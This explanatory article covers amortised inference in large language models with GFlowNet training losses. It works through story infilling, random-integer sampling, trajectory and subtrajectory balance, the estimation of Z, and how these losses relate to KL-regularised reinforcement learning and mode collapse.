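# Amortised inference with off-policy reinforcement learning in large language models: infilling, chain-of-thought reasoning, planning and red-teaming

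## What does it mean to train a language model as a sampler?

A large language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program generates text by drawing one word from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Amortised inference is a way of training a model for tasks that it does badly by just continuing a text, such as writing the missing sentence between a given beginning and ending, finding a line of reasoning that leads to a known answer, or producing a varied set of plans for one goal. In each case a score measures how good a candidate text is. The aim is to train a sampler, a model that produces candidates in proportion to their scores, so that it returns the second-best and tenth-best answers as well as the best.

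*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models, using training losses from a family of methods called generative flow networks (GFlowNets). Moksh Jain and Yoshua Bengio, who both worked on the paper, had earlier helped to develop these methods for designing molecules.

### Why the middle of a text is harder than its end

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token:

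π_ref(w₁ w₂ … w_N) = π_ref(w₁) · π_ref(w₂ | w₁) · … · π_ref(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Here π_ref is the reference model, an ordinary language model that stays frozen while another one learns. The product makes it easy to compute the exact probability of a given text, by multiplying the factors, and to continue a text, by drawing one token at a time. *Machine Learning*, a lecture note from 2025, counts this as a major advantage over older model families, which require sums too large to compute. However, *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) explains that an ordinary language model handles a partly known text efficiently only when the known part comes first.

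Take an example from Hu and colleagues. The input x is "The cat was hungry." The ending y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry." The hidden text h is whatever happened in between, perhaps that she ate a mouse. The distribution over h, once x and y are both fixed, is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

π_ref(h | x, y) = π_ref(h, y | x) / Σ_h′ π_ref(h′, y | x)

The numerator is easy to compute by putting the three pieces in order and multiplying the token probabilities. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every possible middle h′. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible middles of twenty tokens, so computing that sum directly is infeasible.

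Building h one token at a time does not get round the problem. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to

π_ref(hᵢ | x, h₁ … hᵢ₋₁) · π_ref(y | x, h₁ … hᵢ)

and the second factor is the chance that the text so far will eventually arrive at y, averaged over every way of finishing the middle. That is another enormous sum. Plain generation uses the first factor alone, which is why it yields middles that suit the beginning and may contradict the ending. A user can of course put x and y into a prompt and ask for the middle. The model will return something, but nothing ties the distribution of its replies to the posterior.

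The posterior is one case of a target distribution R(h)/Z, where R(h) is a positive score that a computer can evaluate for any single text h, and the normalising constant Z is the sum of R over all texts. For the missing sentence, R(h) is π_ref(h, y | x) and Z is the denominator above. For constrained writing, R(h) might be the probability of the text multiplied by a classifier's score.

Even a simple preference for likelier sentences can produce a target that is hard to sample. Suppose R(h) = π_ref(h | x)^β, where the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the target favours high probability over variety. Say a sentence starts with A with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or with B with probability 0.4, followed by a single ending. At β = 2, the B sentence has 82% of the target probability, because its weight is 0.4² = 0.16, while the ten A sentences have a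 total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities token by token, as a chatbot does at temperature 0.5, samples from a different distribution, in which A is the first token 69% of the time.

Z can be computed by listing every possible answer when there are few of them, but there are too many possible sentences to list. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that a model answers with each integer from 1 to N when asked for a random one. For each integer, the method multiplies the token probabilities by the probability that the answer stops there (otherwise the probability of "1" would include that of "17"), then adds the results for the two usual spellings, with and without a leading space. A hundred integers take at most 200 short passes through the model.

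Papers in this area mostly measure how far a sampler π is from its target p with the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ p) = Σ_h π(h) log(π(h)/p(h)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. KL(π ‖ p) grows mainly when π gives high probability to texts that are rare under p, whereas the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ π), grows when π gives too little probability to texts that are common under p.

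### Searching, maximising, amortising

One way to sample from R/Z is to run a new search for every request. The classic method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from some candidate h, proposes a change to h′, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that depends on R(h′)/R(h) and on how likely the proposal was in each direction. Z cancels in the ratio, so the method never needs it, and a long enough run visits every text at the correct rate. That run can be very long, because two good middles for a story may share almost no words, and a chain that edits a few words at a time has to pass through nonsensical text to get from one to the other. Hu and colleagues give the difficulty of designing good proposals for language as a main reason to use a different approach.

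The computation must also be repeated for each request. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used MCMC to draw answers to mathematics problems from a sharpened version of a base model, and generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead extends many partial texts in parallel, and reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster than the MCMC method.

Reward maximisation uses reinforcement learning to train the model to maximise the expected reward of the texts it produces. The model is treated as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, where each action is a token. The reward is a number that grades the finished text. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm of this type. Generating a text takes no more compute after this training than before, but the outputs can lose variety. If one text has the highest reward, the policy with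 the highest expected reward produces that text every time. A penalty for drifting away from π_ref, common in practice, changes this optimum. Without one, variety survives only because training stops early or because several texts tie, and the usual outcome is mode collapse, where the model produces a few similar outputs even though many good ones exist.

Amortised inference keeps the target of the first route and, like the second, needs little computation to generate. Training adjusts a policy π(h | x, y) until the product of its token probabilities is close to R(h)/Z. Afterwards each request needs only one ordinary generation, and because x and y are inputs to the policy, it can also handle requests that did not occur in training. The method is called "amortised" because the computation used in training is spread over all later requests, as accounting spreads a large expense over time.

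*From Mice to Trains* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a statistical problem about networks, unrelated to language. Training a sampler took 38 minutes, after which it handled each new case in under a second. MCMC took 33 minutes for 500 test cases, or about four seconds each. Training therefore starts to save time overall somewhere beyond 600 cases. According to a comparison that accompanies *GenSBI* (2026), a software package for this kind of inference, MCMC also has advantages that a trained sampler lacks, including guaranteed convergence in the long run and diagnostics that can reveal a failed run. The lack of diagnostics matters because an amortised sampler that has missed half of its target distribution still returns fluent, plausible samples.

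On-policy training uses texts that the current version of the policy has just generated. Basic policy-gradient methods require this because their update is an average over the policy's own outputs. Off-policy training also learns from other texts, such as older samples from a replay buffer, outputs sampled at a higher temperature, and examples written by people. GFlowNet losses allow off-policy training because the correct policy has zero loss on every text, so the choice of training texts does not change the solution, provided that they cover the space of possible texts. Hu and colleagues mixed fresh samples, samples at altered temperatures, and stored samples in each batch.

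### From molecules to sentences

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets to generate batches of candidate drug molecules for testing. A computer model can quickly predict how well a molecule binds to a protein, but it is sometimes wrong. A chemist who can afford two hundred laboratory tests therefore gains little from testing two hundred near-copies of the top-scoring molecule. It is better to sample molecules in proportion to their predicted scores, which gives the chemist a varied set of promising ones to test.

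Their method treats building a molecule as water running through pipes. The molecule grows fragment by fragment, and each partial molecule is a junction. Water enters at the empty molecule and leaves at the finished ones, with the outflow at each finished molecule equal to its score R. If inflow equals outflow at every junction, the total entering is Z, and choosing each next fragment with probability proportional to the flow along its pipe produces a given molecule with probability R/Z. A neural network learns the flows. Bengio and colleagues proved that perfectly balanced flows give this distribution, and that training can use construction sequences from any source with broad enough coverage.

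The flow network is needed because the same molecule can be built in many orders. A method that ignored this would sample a molecule with a thousand possible orders a thousand times too often. Text written from left to right has only one order, so this problem doesn't arise and the losses are simpler.

In a space of up to 10¹⁶ molecules and partial molecules, the method found more varied molecules than PPO or an MCMC method, as intended. The average pairwise similarity among its 1,000 best molecules was 0.44, compared with 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MCMC, where 1 means identical chemical fingerprints. The method also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular skeletons with a score above 8, while MCMC found fewer than 100. MCMC would have converged to the same distribution given unlimited time, so the method's advantage over it was speed.

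### The random-integer experiment

Hu and colleagues introduced the approach for language with a deliberately small task, generating random integers. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin had found in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* that language models sample poorly from even simple distributions. Hu and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, for an integer "drawn uniformly between 0 and 100", and its answers were far from uniform. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model with PPO and another with a GFlowNet loss, and plotted 512,000 integers from each.

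After PPO, most outputs were valid integers, but some were still far more frequent than others. GFlowNet fine-tuning made the distribution flat, with a KL divergence to the uniform target of 9.75 × 10⁻⁵, down from 3.37 for the original model. If the divergence was computed with the model's distribution as the first argument, 3.37 means that the original model's answers had about as much variety as an even choice among three or four integers. The fine-tuned model's result is as good as the experiment could show, because 512,000 draws from a perfectly uniform generator over 101 integers would give a divergence of about 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ on average by chance alone.

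PPO fails because it maximises expected reward, moving the model along the gradient Σ_h R(h) ∇π(h). If every valid integer has a reward of 1 and everything else 0, this sum is the gradient of the total probability of a valid answer. Training raises that total towards 1, where the expected gradient is zero however unevenly the probability is divided among the integers. A model that always answers 42 therefore gets the same expected reward as one that chooses uniformly. Under a GFlowNet loss, by contrast, equal rewards imply equal probabilities. If the model gives 42 as its answer 30% of the time when the target share R/Z is 1%, the loss on that answer is large, and the update makes 42 less likely.

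The test is easy because it has only about a hundred short answers, and training can visit each of them many times. It is therefore little evidence of whether the method can find good texts among 10⁹⁴. But the weakness it exposes has lasted. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from fifteen distributions, one number per call. Ten of the eleven failed the statistical test on all fifteen.

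Hu and colleagues trace the skew partly to pretraining, where some numbers are more common in the data. Later measurements suggest that a larger cause is instruction tuning, the training after pretraining that teaches a model to follow requests. It made the choice of number less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared. In one pair, Gemma 3 4B choosing from 1 to 30, the share of probability on the wrong integers rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that GPT-4o picks 42 in 78% of calls when the range is 1 to 100. On five small sampling tasks, GPT-4o wrote out the target probabilities far more accurately than it sampled from them, with errors of 0.03 and 0.52 on the same measure.

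Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be trained more simply to produce random integers, by supervised fine-tuning on numbers drawn from any random number generator. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, did essentially this with 12 models and 24 families of mathematical distributions. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four, even on families absent from training.

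Supervised training works there because samples from the target are easy to get. In the hungry cat example, there are no such samples to start from. Imitation would need many middle sentences drawn from the posterior, and drawing them is the problem to be solved. A collection of stories has only one middle for each beginning and ending, written by a person whose choices may not follow π_ref. A GFlowNet loss needs only candidate texts, from any source, and the value of R for each.

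## How do the training losses work?

A GFlowNet loss compares, for one text at a time, the probability that the policy gives the text with the probability that it should have. The policy is correct when π(h) = R(h)/Z for every text h. (All three quantities depend on the input x, which the formulas leave out until it matters.) Taking natural logarithms and moving everything to one side gives

log Z + log π(h) − log R(h) = 0

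The left side is the residual, δ(h). A positive residual means that the policy produces h too often, and a negative one that it produces h too rarely. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed training on the squared residual:

L(h) = (log Z_θ + log π(h) − log R(h))²

The true Z is unknown, so training learns an estimate, Z_θ, together with the policy. The term log π(h) is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token in h and of stopping after the last one.

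If the loss is zero on every text, the sampler is correct. Then π(h) = R(h)/Z_θ for every h, and because the probabilities add up to one, Z_θ must equal the sum of R over all texts, which is Z. The logarithm matters because texts have tiny probabilities. If a sentence should have probability 10⁻²⁷ but has 10⁻³⁰, the difference is negligible, but the residual is −6.9.

For molecules, the loss has one more factor, the backward policy, which splits the reward for a finished molecule among the orders in which it could have been built. Text is generated in only one order, so this factor is always 1 and drops out.

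Trajectory balance replaced losses that enforce balance at each junction separately. With those earlier losses, the effect of finding a high-scoring object spreads back towards the first choices one step at a time, whereas trajectory balance adjusts every choice in the sequence at once. On the molecule task, it also ran up to five times faster than the original flow-matching loss, mainly because it needs fewer network evaluations.

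### An example with three texts

Suppose only three texts are possible, A, B and C, with scores 4, 2 and 2. The scores sum to Z = 8. For now, the policy produces A far too often and Z_θ has the correct value.

| Text | R | Target R/Z | Policy π | Residual δ | Loss δ² | π after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | log 1.6 = 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | log 0.4 = −0.92 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
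| C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | log 0.4 = −0.92 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The gradient of the loss on a text is 2δ(h) ∇log π(h), so a training step on A makes A less likely and a step on B makes B more likely. Since probabilities add up to one, the step on B lowers the probability of A the most and that of C a little, even though C is also too rare. The step on C has the same effect with B and C swapped. The last column shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 on the logits (the numbers that the model converts into probabilities), averaged over the policy's own samples. At the target, all three residuals are zero, because log(8 × 0.5 / 4) = 0 for A and log(8 × 0.25 / 2) = 0 for B and C.

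### The link with the KL divergence

When the training texts come from the current policy, the average gradient of trajectory balance is exactly twice the gradient of KL(π ‖ p), where p = R/Z is the target. To see why, differentiate the divergence:

∇KL(π ‖ p) = Σ_h π(h) log(π(h)/p(h)) ∇log π(h) + Σ_h π(h) ∇log π(h)

The last sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. The average gradient of the loss under the policy's own samples is Σ_h π(h) · 2δ(h) · ∇log π(h). If Z_θ is correct, δ(h) is log(π(h)/p(h)), and the average gradient is twice the first sum. If Z_θ is wrong, every residual shifts by the same constant, but the average gradient doesn't change because the constant multiplies a sum that is zero. In the example, the gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.22 for the KL divergence and 0.44 for the loss.

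Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved the identity for GFlowNets in general. It places on-policy trajectory balance within variational inference, an older family of methods that fit a tractable distribution to an intractable one. They also found that the learned log Z_θ acts as a baseline, because gradient descent on it computes exactly the kind of running average that policy-gradient methods commonly subtract from the quantity they average. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

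The identity also shows that on-policy training does little to correct the policy on texts it rarely produces, because each text's contribution to the gradient includes the factor π(h). Suppose the policy in the example were further from the target, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The loss on B would be 10.4, but the average gradient for B's logit would be only 0.08, because B would rarely appear in a batch. If a batch contained the three texts equally often, the gradient would be about 28 times as large. On-policy training can therefore leave a collapsed policy almost unchanged, even though the loss is minimised by a varied distribution.

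Both calculations deliberately hold the sampling distribution fixed during each update, even though the samples come from the policy being trained. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) analyses what happens if the gradient also accounts for the policy's effect on which texts are sampled. This adds a second term, which lowers the average loss by steering the policy away from texts with large errors. When the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the usual term reduces A's logit at a rate of 0.15, while the second term increases it at 0.19. Following the full gradient would make A even more frequent, because the policy can avoid the large losses on B and C by producing only A.

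Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita reverse the sign of the second term only for texts with negative residuals. Reversing it for every text does not solve the problem, because it also reinforces texts that are already too frequent. In their simplified models, the selective reversal keeps the correct solution as the only equilibrium that gives every text some probability. On standard GFlowNet benchmarks, it converged faster than ordinary trajectory balance.

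### Why the samples can come from elsewhere

Training on other texts requires their distribution μ to have full support, meaning it gives every possible text a positive probability. Changing μ then changes only the weights of the squared residuals in the average loss.

The gradient of the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own samples. As *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains, estimating it from other texts requires weighting each text by π(h)/μ(h), the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the sampler. These weights vary enormously for long texts. If the policy gives each of twenty tokens 1.5 times the probability that the sampler gave it, the weight is about 3,300, and one text can outweigh the rest of the batch. Trajectory balance needs no weights, but its off-policy updates no longer follow the gradient of KL(π ‖ p). They follow the gradient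 of a different average with the same minimum.

The three kinds of sample that Hu and colleagues mix in each batch complement one another:

- The current policy supplies texts that it already considers likely, including those that it produces too often.
- A tempered version of the policy, sampled at a different temperature, supplies texts that the policy itself rarely produces. In the example, a temperature of 2 turns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, so B and C appear twice as often.
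- A replay buffer supplies past texts, so a good text that the policy found once still contributes after the policy has stopped producing it. For story infilling, the buffer also starts out with middles written by people.

Almost any sampler meets the full-support requirement, because a language model gives every token a positive probability. Even a sampler that would need 10³⁰ attempts to produce a particular good sentence meets it. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva et al., 2026) describes the usual failure, in which a policy has nearly collapsed onto a few high-reward regions. Mixing in random actions then helps little, because a random walk is also very unlikely to reach the other regions. The paper instead trains a second GFlowNet to sample high-reward objects to which the first gives too little probability. The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the target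 exactly. If it cannot, some error remains, and the choice of μ determines which texts it affects.

How much does a small but nonzero loss reveal about the sampler? Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, derived a bound. For text it takes the form

KL(π ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ π) ≤ c √(κ · L̄)

where L̄ is the average trajectory balance loss over the training texts and c is the sum of |π(h) − p(h)| over all texts, which is at most 2. The coverage factor κ compares each text's share of that sum with its share of the training samples, and takes the largest ratio. The argument is short. The left side equals Σ_h (π(h) − p(h)) δ(h), because any error in log Z_θ cancels, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) bounds this by the root of the average squared residual.

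In the example, the true value of the left side is 0.42. On-policy samples have an average loss of 0.34 and a κ of 2.5, which gives a bound of 0.56. Samples at temperature 2 have a higher average loss, 0.48, but κ falls to 1.2 and the bound tightens to 0.46. A sampler that picks A 99.8% of the time has the lowest average loss, 0.22, but its κ is 250, which gives a useless bound of 4.5. A falling loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the policy is approaching its target, unless the training data includes texts on which the policy is wrong. Nobody can compute κ in practice, because that requires knowing p.

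The same paper shows that, under its assumptions, the expected loss after T steps falls as 1/T and the sum of the two divergences as 1/√T, down to a floor set by what the network cannot represent. These convergence rates still hold when the sampler changes along with the policy, if its changes have a small enough effect on the loss. Replay, tempering and slow updates of the sampler all help keep that effect small. Hu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions still need checking for neural networks. Bounded κ is probably the hardest condition to meet in language, because there are so many possible texts.

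### Ways to handle Z

An error in log Z_θ adds noise to on-policy updates without changing their average direction, but it does change the average direction of off-policy updates. For example, if the policy already matches the target but Z_θ is too small, every residual is the same negative number. Each step then raises the probability of whatever texts are in the batch, so the policy drifts towards imitating its replay buffer. If Z_θ is too large, the policy drifts away from the buffer. The drift stops only when Z_θ is accurate.

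The simplest estimate is a single trainable parameter, log Z_θ. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues use this method and found that it helps to give log Z_θ a higher learning rate than the policy. In one set of experiments they used 0.1 for log Z_θ and 0.001 for the policy. While the policy still differs from the target p, on-policy training pulls the estimate towards a value below the true one, because the average of log R(h) − log π(h) is log Z − KL(π ‖ p). In the example, the estimate would settle at 6.6 instead of 8 if the policy stayed fixed.

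One number is enough for a single target, such as the random integers, but not for a model that handles many inputs. In story infilling, Z is the probability π_ref(y | x) that the reference model gives the ending y after the beginning x, summed over all possible middles, and it differs by many orders of magnitude between stories. A second option is to learn a function, log Z_θ(x), typically a small network that takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input. This function can in principle generalise to new prompts, but an error on any of them causes the drift described above, and later work on large models had trouble with it.

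A third option is to estimate log Z(x) afresh from each batch. Take K texts for the same prompt and average:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [log R(h_k) − log π(h_k)]

Substituting this estimate of Z into trajectory balance turns the average loss into the variance of log π(h) − log R(h) within the group. This is the log-variance or VarGrad loss, which GFlowNet researchers rediscovered from earlier work, according to *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024). It also works with off-policy samples. The estimate of Z is rough while the policy is wrong, but this doesn't change the optimum, because the variance is zero on all texts only if π is proportional to R. The loss requires several samples for each prompt.

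Fawkes and Hartford (2026) point out in *f-Trajectory Balance* that Moonshot AI used a close relative of this loss to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. Its target is an older version of the policy multiplied by exp(β · reward), and it estimates log Z as β times the group's average reward. This estimate omits the average of log(π_old/π), which is zero when the samples are fresh and small when they are slightly old.

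The fourth option is to compare two texts, so that Z cancels. If π(h) = R(h)/Z holds for both h and h′, dividing one equation by the other leaves π(h)/π(h′) = R(h)/R(h′). Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, turned this into a loss for automated red-teaming, the use of one model to find prompts that make another misbehave:

L(h, h′) = (log [π(h)/π(h′)] − log [R(h)/R(h′)])²

In the example, A is eight times as likely as B when it should be twice as likely, so this pair has a residual of log 4 = 1.39. The probabilities of B and C are both wrong, but their ratio is right, so their residual is zero and the error shows up only when one of them is compared with A.

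Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the instability of trajectory balance in red-teaming to the learned Z, and present the pairwise loss as a way to avoid learning Z. Comparing all pairs in a batch gives the VarGrad loss, which estimates Z from the batch, up to a constant factor, because the average squared difference between two independent samples is twice their variance. For a batch of N texts, the N² comparisons add little computation, since they are simple arithmetic on N log-probabilities and the network still processes each text only once. With more than one prompt, both texts in a pair must answer the same prompt, since otherwise their values of Z would not cancel.

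### Subtrajectory balance

Trajectory balance gives one residual for a whole text. If a twenty-token sentence has a residual of −3, the loss does not show which tokens caused it, and the update makes all twenty more likely. Averaging over many texts eventually corrects this, but the gradients are noisy.

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, addressed this by applying the balance condition to parts of a sequence. Write gᵢ for the first i tokens of h. The flow F(gᵢ) is the total score of all complete texts that begin with gᵢ, so the flow at the empty text is Z. For a correct policy, the flow at a longer prefix is the flow at the shorter one times the probability of the tokens in between:

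F(gⱼ) = F(gᵢ) · π(hᵢ₊₁ … hⱼ | gᵢ)

The left side of the general equation includes the backward policy, which is again 1 for text. The subtrajectory balance loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. F(gᵢ) is as hard to compute as Z, so Madan and colleagues train a network to estimate it.

Hu and colleagues avoid this extra network. In their setting a text may stop after any token, so every prefix is also a complete text with a score R(gᵢ) of its own. For a correct policy, the share of the flow at gᵢ that goes to stopping must equal this score:

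F(gᵢ) · π(stop | gᵢ) = R(gᵢ), and therefore F(gᵢ) = R(gᵢ) / π(stop | gᵢ)

Substituting this for both flows, and adding up the losses for all stretches of an n-token text, gives the loss that they used:

L(h) = Σ_{0≤i<j≤n} ( log [R(gᵢ) · π(hᵢ₊₁ … hⱼ | gᵢ) · π(stop | gⱼ)] − log [R(gⱼ) · π(stop | gᵢ)] )²

Neither Z nor F appears in it, and the policy is the only thing to learn.

Suppose A is "She ate", B is "She ate fish" and C is "She ate mice", with the first two words given. The policy stops after "ate" with probability 0.8, which implies a flow of 4/0.8 = 5 at that point. One tenth of this, 0.5, continues to "fish", where the flow should be 2. The residual is log(0.5/2) = −1.39, the same size as for the pair A and B above. The sizes match because each term in the sum compares two complete texts, h cut off after i tokens and h cut off after j, as multiplying out the token probabilities shows.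 Hu and colleagues' loss is the pairwise loss applied to shortened versions of the same text.

A twenty-token text has 210 such pairs. Using them all adds little computation, as Madan and colleagues note for the general loss, because one pass through the network yields all the token probabilities. Scoring can take more computation. In infilling, R(gᵢ) includes the probability of the given ending after the shortened middle, so the reference model has to score the ending after each of the 21 possible stopping points.

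Madan and colleagues weight a stretch of length j − i by λ^(j−i). Only single steps count as λ approaches zero, and the loss becomes trajectory balance, which uses only the whole sequence, as λ grows without limit. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1, so all stretches count equally. The choice of λ trades bias against noise. Madan and colleagues compared gradients from 64 and 1,024 samples on an 8 × 8 grid. The single-step loss gave the most consistent gradients, and trajectory balance gave the least consistent. In the middle of training, the 64-sample gradient of subtrajectory balance was closer to the 1,024-sample gradient of trajectory balance than the 64-sample gradient of trajectory balance was.

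The advantage of subtrajectory balance over trajectory balance was largest for long sequences. In a task that builds proteins of 237 amino acids from left to right, the 100 best sequences had an average predicted score of 1.18 with subtrajectory balance and 0.76 with trajectory balance, with the same diversity. For antimicrobial peptides of up to 60 amino acids, the scores were 0.96 and 0.90, and subtrajectory balance also gave higher diversity. These experiments used a learned F, so they are more direct evidence for the general idea than for Hu and colleagues' version. That version also requires a meaningful score for every shortened text, which is available for sentences but may not be for an unfinished mathematical proof.

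### Other functions of the residual

Fawkes and Hartford proved that any smooth, strictly convex function of the residual with its minimum at zero can replace the squared residual as the loss without changing the optimum, provided that the samples cover the target. They also proved that each such function corresponds to a particular measure of the difference between π and p. With on-policy samples, the average gradient of the loss is the gradient of that measure. Half the squared residual corresponds to KL(π ‖ p), which is consistent with the factor of two above.

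One family of such losses has a parameter α:

ℓ_α(δ) = (e^{(α−1)δ} − 1)/(α−1)² − δ/(α−1)

As α approaches 1, this loss becomes δ²/2, which is ordinary trajectory balance. A text that the policy generates about 150 times too rarely (δ = −5) and one that it generates about 150 times too often (δ = 5) then both have a loss of 12.5. At α = 0, the loss is e^(−δ) + δ − 1, which corresponds to KL(p ‖ π), the divergence that grows when the policy gives too little probability to texts that are common under p. The same two texts then have losses of 142 and 4 respectively. Values of α above 1 penalise texts that are too frequent more than texts that are too rare.

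All these losses share one optimum, so the choice between them affects only how training approaches it and where training stops short, but in practice this changed the results. On a grid with a high-reward region in each of its four corners, training with α = 0 or α = 0.5 found all four regions sooner than training with trajectory balance, while training with α = 2 got stuck in the first region it reached. In a molecule task, α = 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, and α = 1.2 led to mode collapse. Raising α gradually from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the most varied high-reward molecules. Fawkes and Hartford saw a similar trade-off between reward and variety in language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems.

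The exponential makes these losses numerically unstable when the target is very sharp. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an inverse temperature β of 200, scores can differ by a factor of e²⁰⁰, which overflows 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Fawkes and Hartford therefore divide the residual by β before applying the function. This doesn't change the optimum, because the scaled residual is zero exactly when the original is.

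## How does this differ from ordinary reinforcement learning?

Papers on GFlowNets, including the one by Hu and colleagues, usually contrast samplers with policies trained to maximise expected reward alone. Adding the common penalty for moving away from a reference model, however, turns reward maximisation into a sampling problem.

### The shared optimum

Let r(h) be the reward for text h, and let 1/β be the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

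J(π) = Σ_h π(h) r(h) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now define a target distribution from the same ingredients:

p(h) = π_ref(h) · exp(β r(h)) / Z

Writing out the divergence between π and p gives

KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β Σ_h π(h) r(h) + log Z

The first two terms on the right equal −β J(π), so

J(π) = (1/β) [log Z − KL(π ‖ p)]

Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π = p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and traces the result to earlier work by Korbak and colleagues. A GFlowNet with R(h) = π_ref(h) · exp(β r(h)) has the same optimum, and on fresh samples the two methods have the same average gradient, up to scale.

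Story infilling is a case of this. Its score, π_ref(h, y | x), is the probability of the middle h given the beginning x, multiplied by the probability of the ending y given both. That equals π_ref(h | x) · exp(β r(h)) with β = 1 and r(h) = log π_ref(y | x, h). The optimum of PPO with this reward and a KL penalty of weight 1 would therefore be the posterior over middles. Korbak, Perez and Buckley made the general point in *RL with KL Penalties is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* (2022) that the reference model is the prior, exp(β r) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior.

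### A common method and a rare one

Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct methods. The reference model uses the common one with probability 0.30 and the rare one with probability 0.01, and otherwise gets the answer wrong. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| β | Common method | Rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.018 | 0.450 |
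| 5 | 0.953 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.032 | 0.0001 |

Weakening the penalty, which means raising β, removes the wrong answers but leaves the common method 30 times as likely as the rare one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain this with the ratio of two probabilities at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

p(h)/p(h′) = [π_ref(h)/π_ref(h′)] · exp(β [r(h) − r(h′)])

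When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 at every β, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference model. *SAGE* (2026) likewise concludes from the multiplicative form of the optimum that this kind of training neglects rare correct answers. However, the rare method does become three times as likely as before. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact optimum never makes a correct answer less likely than it was under the reference model, so if training loses correct answers, the cause is something other than the optimum itself.

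Unequal rewards can concentrate the target much more. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the higher-reward text is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the optimum.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a formal result that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. This is consistent with the point above, because the result only guarantees that every answer keeps a probability above zero. At β = 1,000, the wrong answers in the example satisfy the guarantee with a total probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for one ever to be sampled in practice.

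Giving the two methods equal probability requires a different target, such as R(h) = exp(β r(h)), which leaves out the reference factor. With only three possible outcomes and β = 5, each method would get a probability of about 0.498. This fails with real text, because almost all of the 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token texts are nonsense, and each nonsense text has a weight of 1. Correct texts would get a noticeable share of the probability only if β were around 200, and the target would then give a normal solution no more weight than a bizarrely worded one.

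The random-integer task avoids this problem because every text other than a valid integer scores close to zero. Its uniform target does not include the original model's probability, π_ref(h), so the flat distribution that Hu and colleagues obtained comes from both the target and the loss. A GFlowNet trained on π_ref(h) · exp(β r(h)) would have kept the original model's relative probabilities for the integers.

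GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of rare good answers. Their method takes as its anchor the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model, then adds (1/β) · log[π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(h)] to the reward of every other good answer h. In the example at β = 5, the rare method's reward rises by log(30)/5 = 0.68, and the optimal probabilities become 0.496, 0.496 and 0.008. Wrong answers are still weighted by their reference probability, so nonsense stays rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that equally good outcomes count equally no matter how rarely they appear.

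### Earlier equivalences

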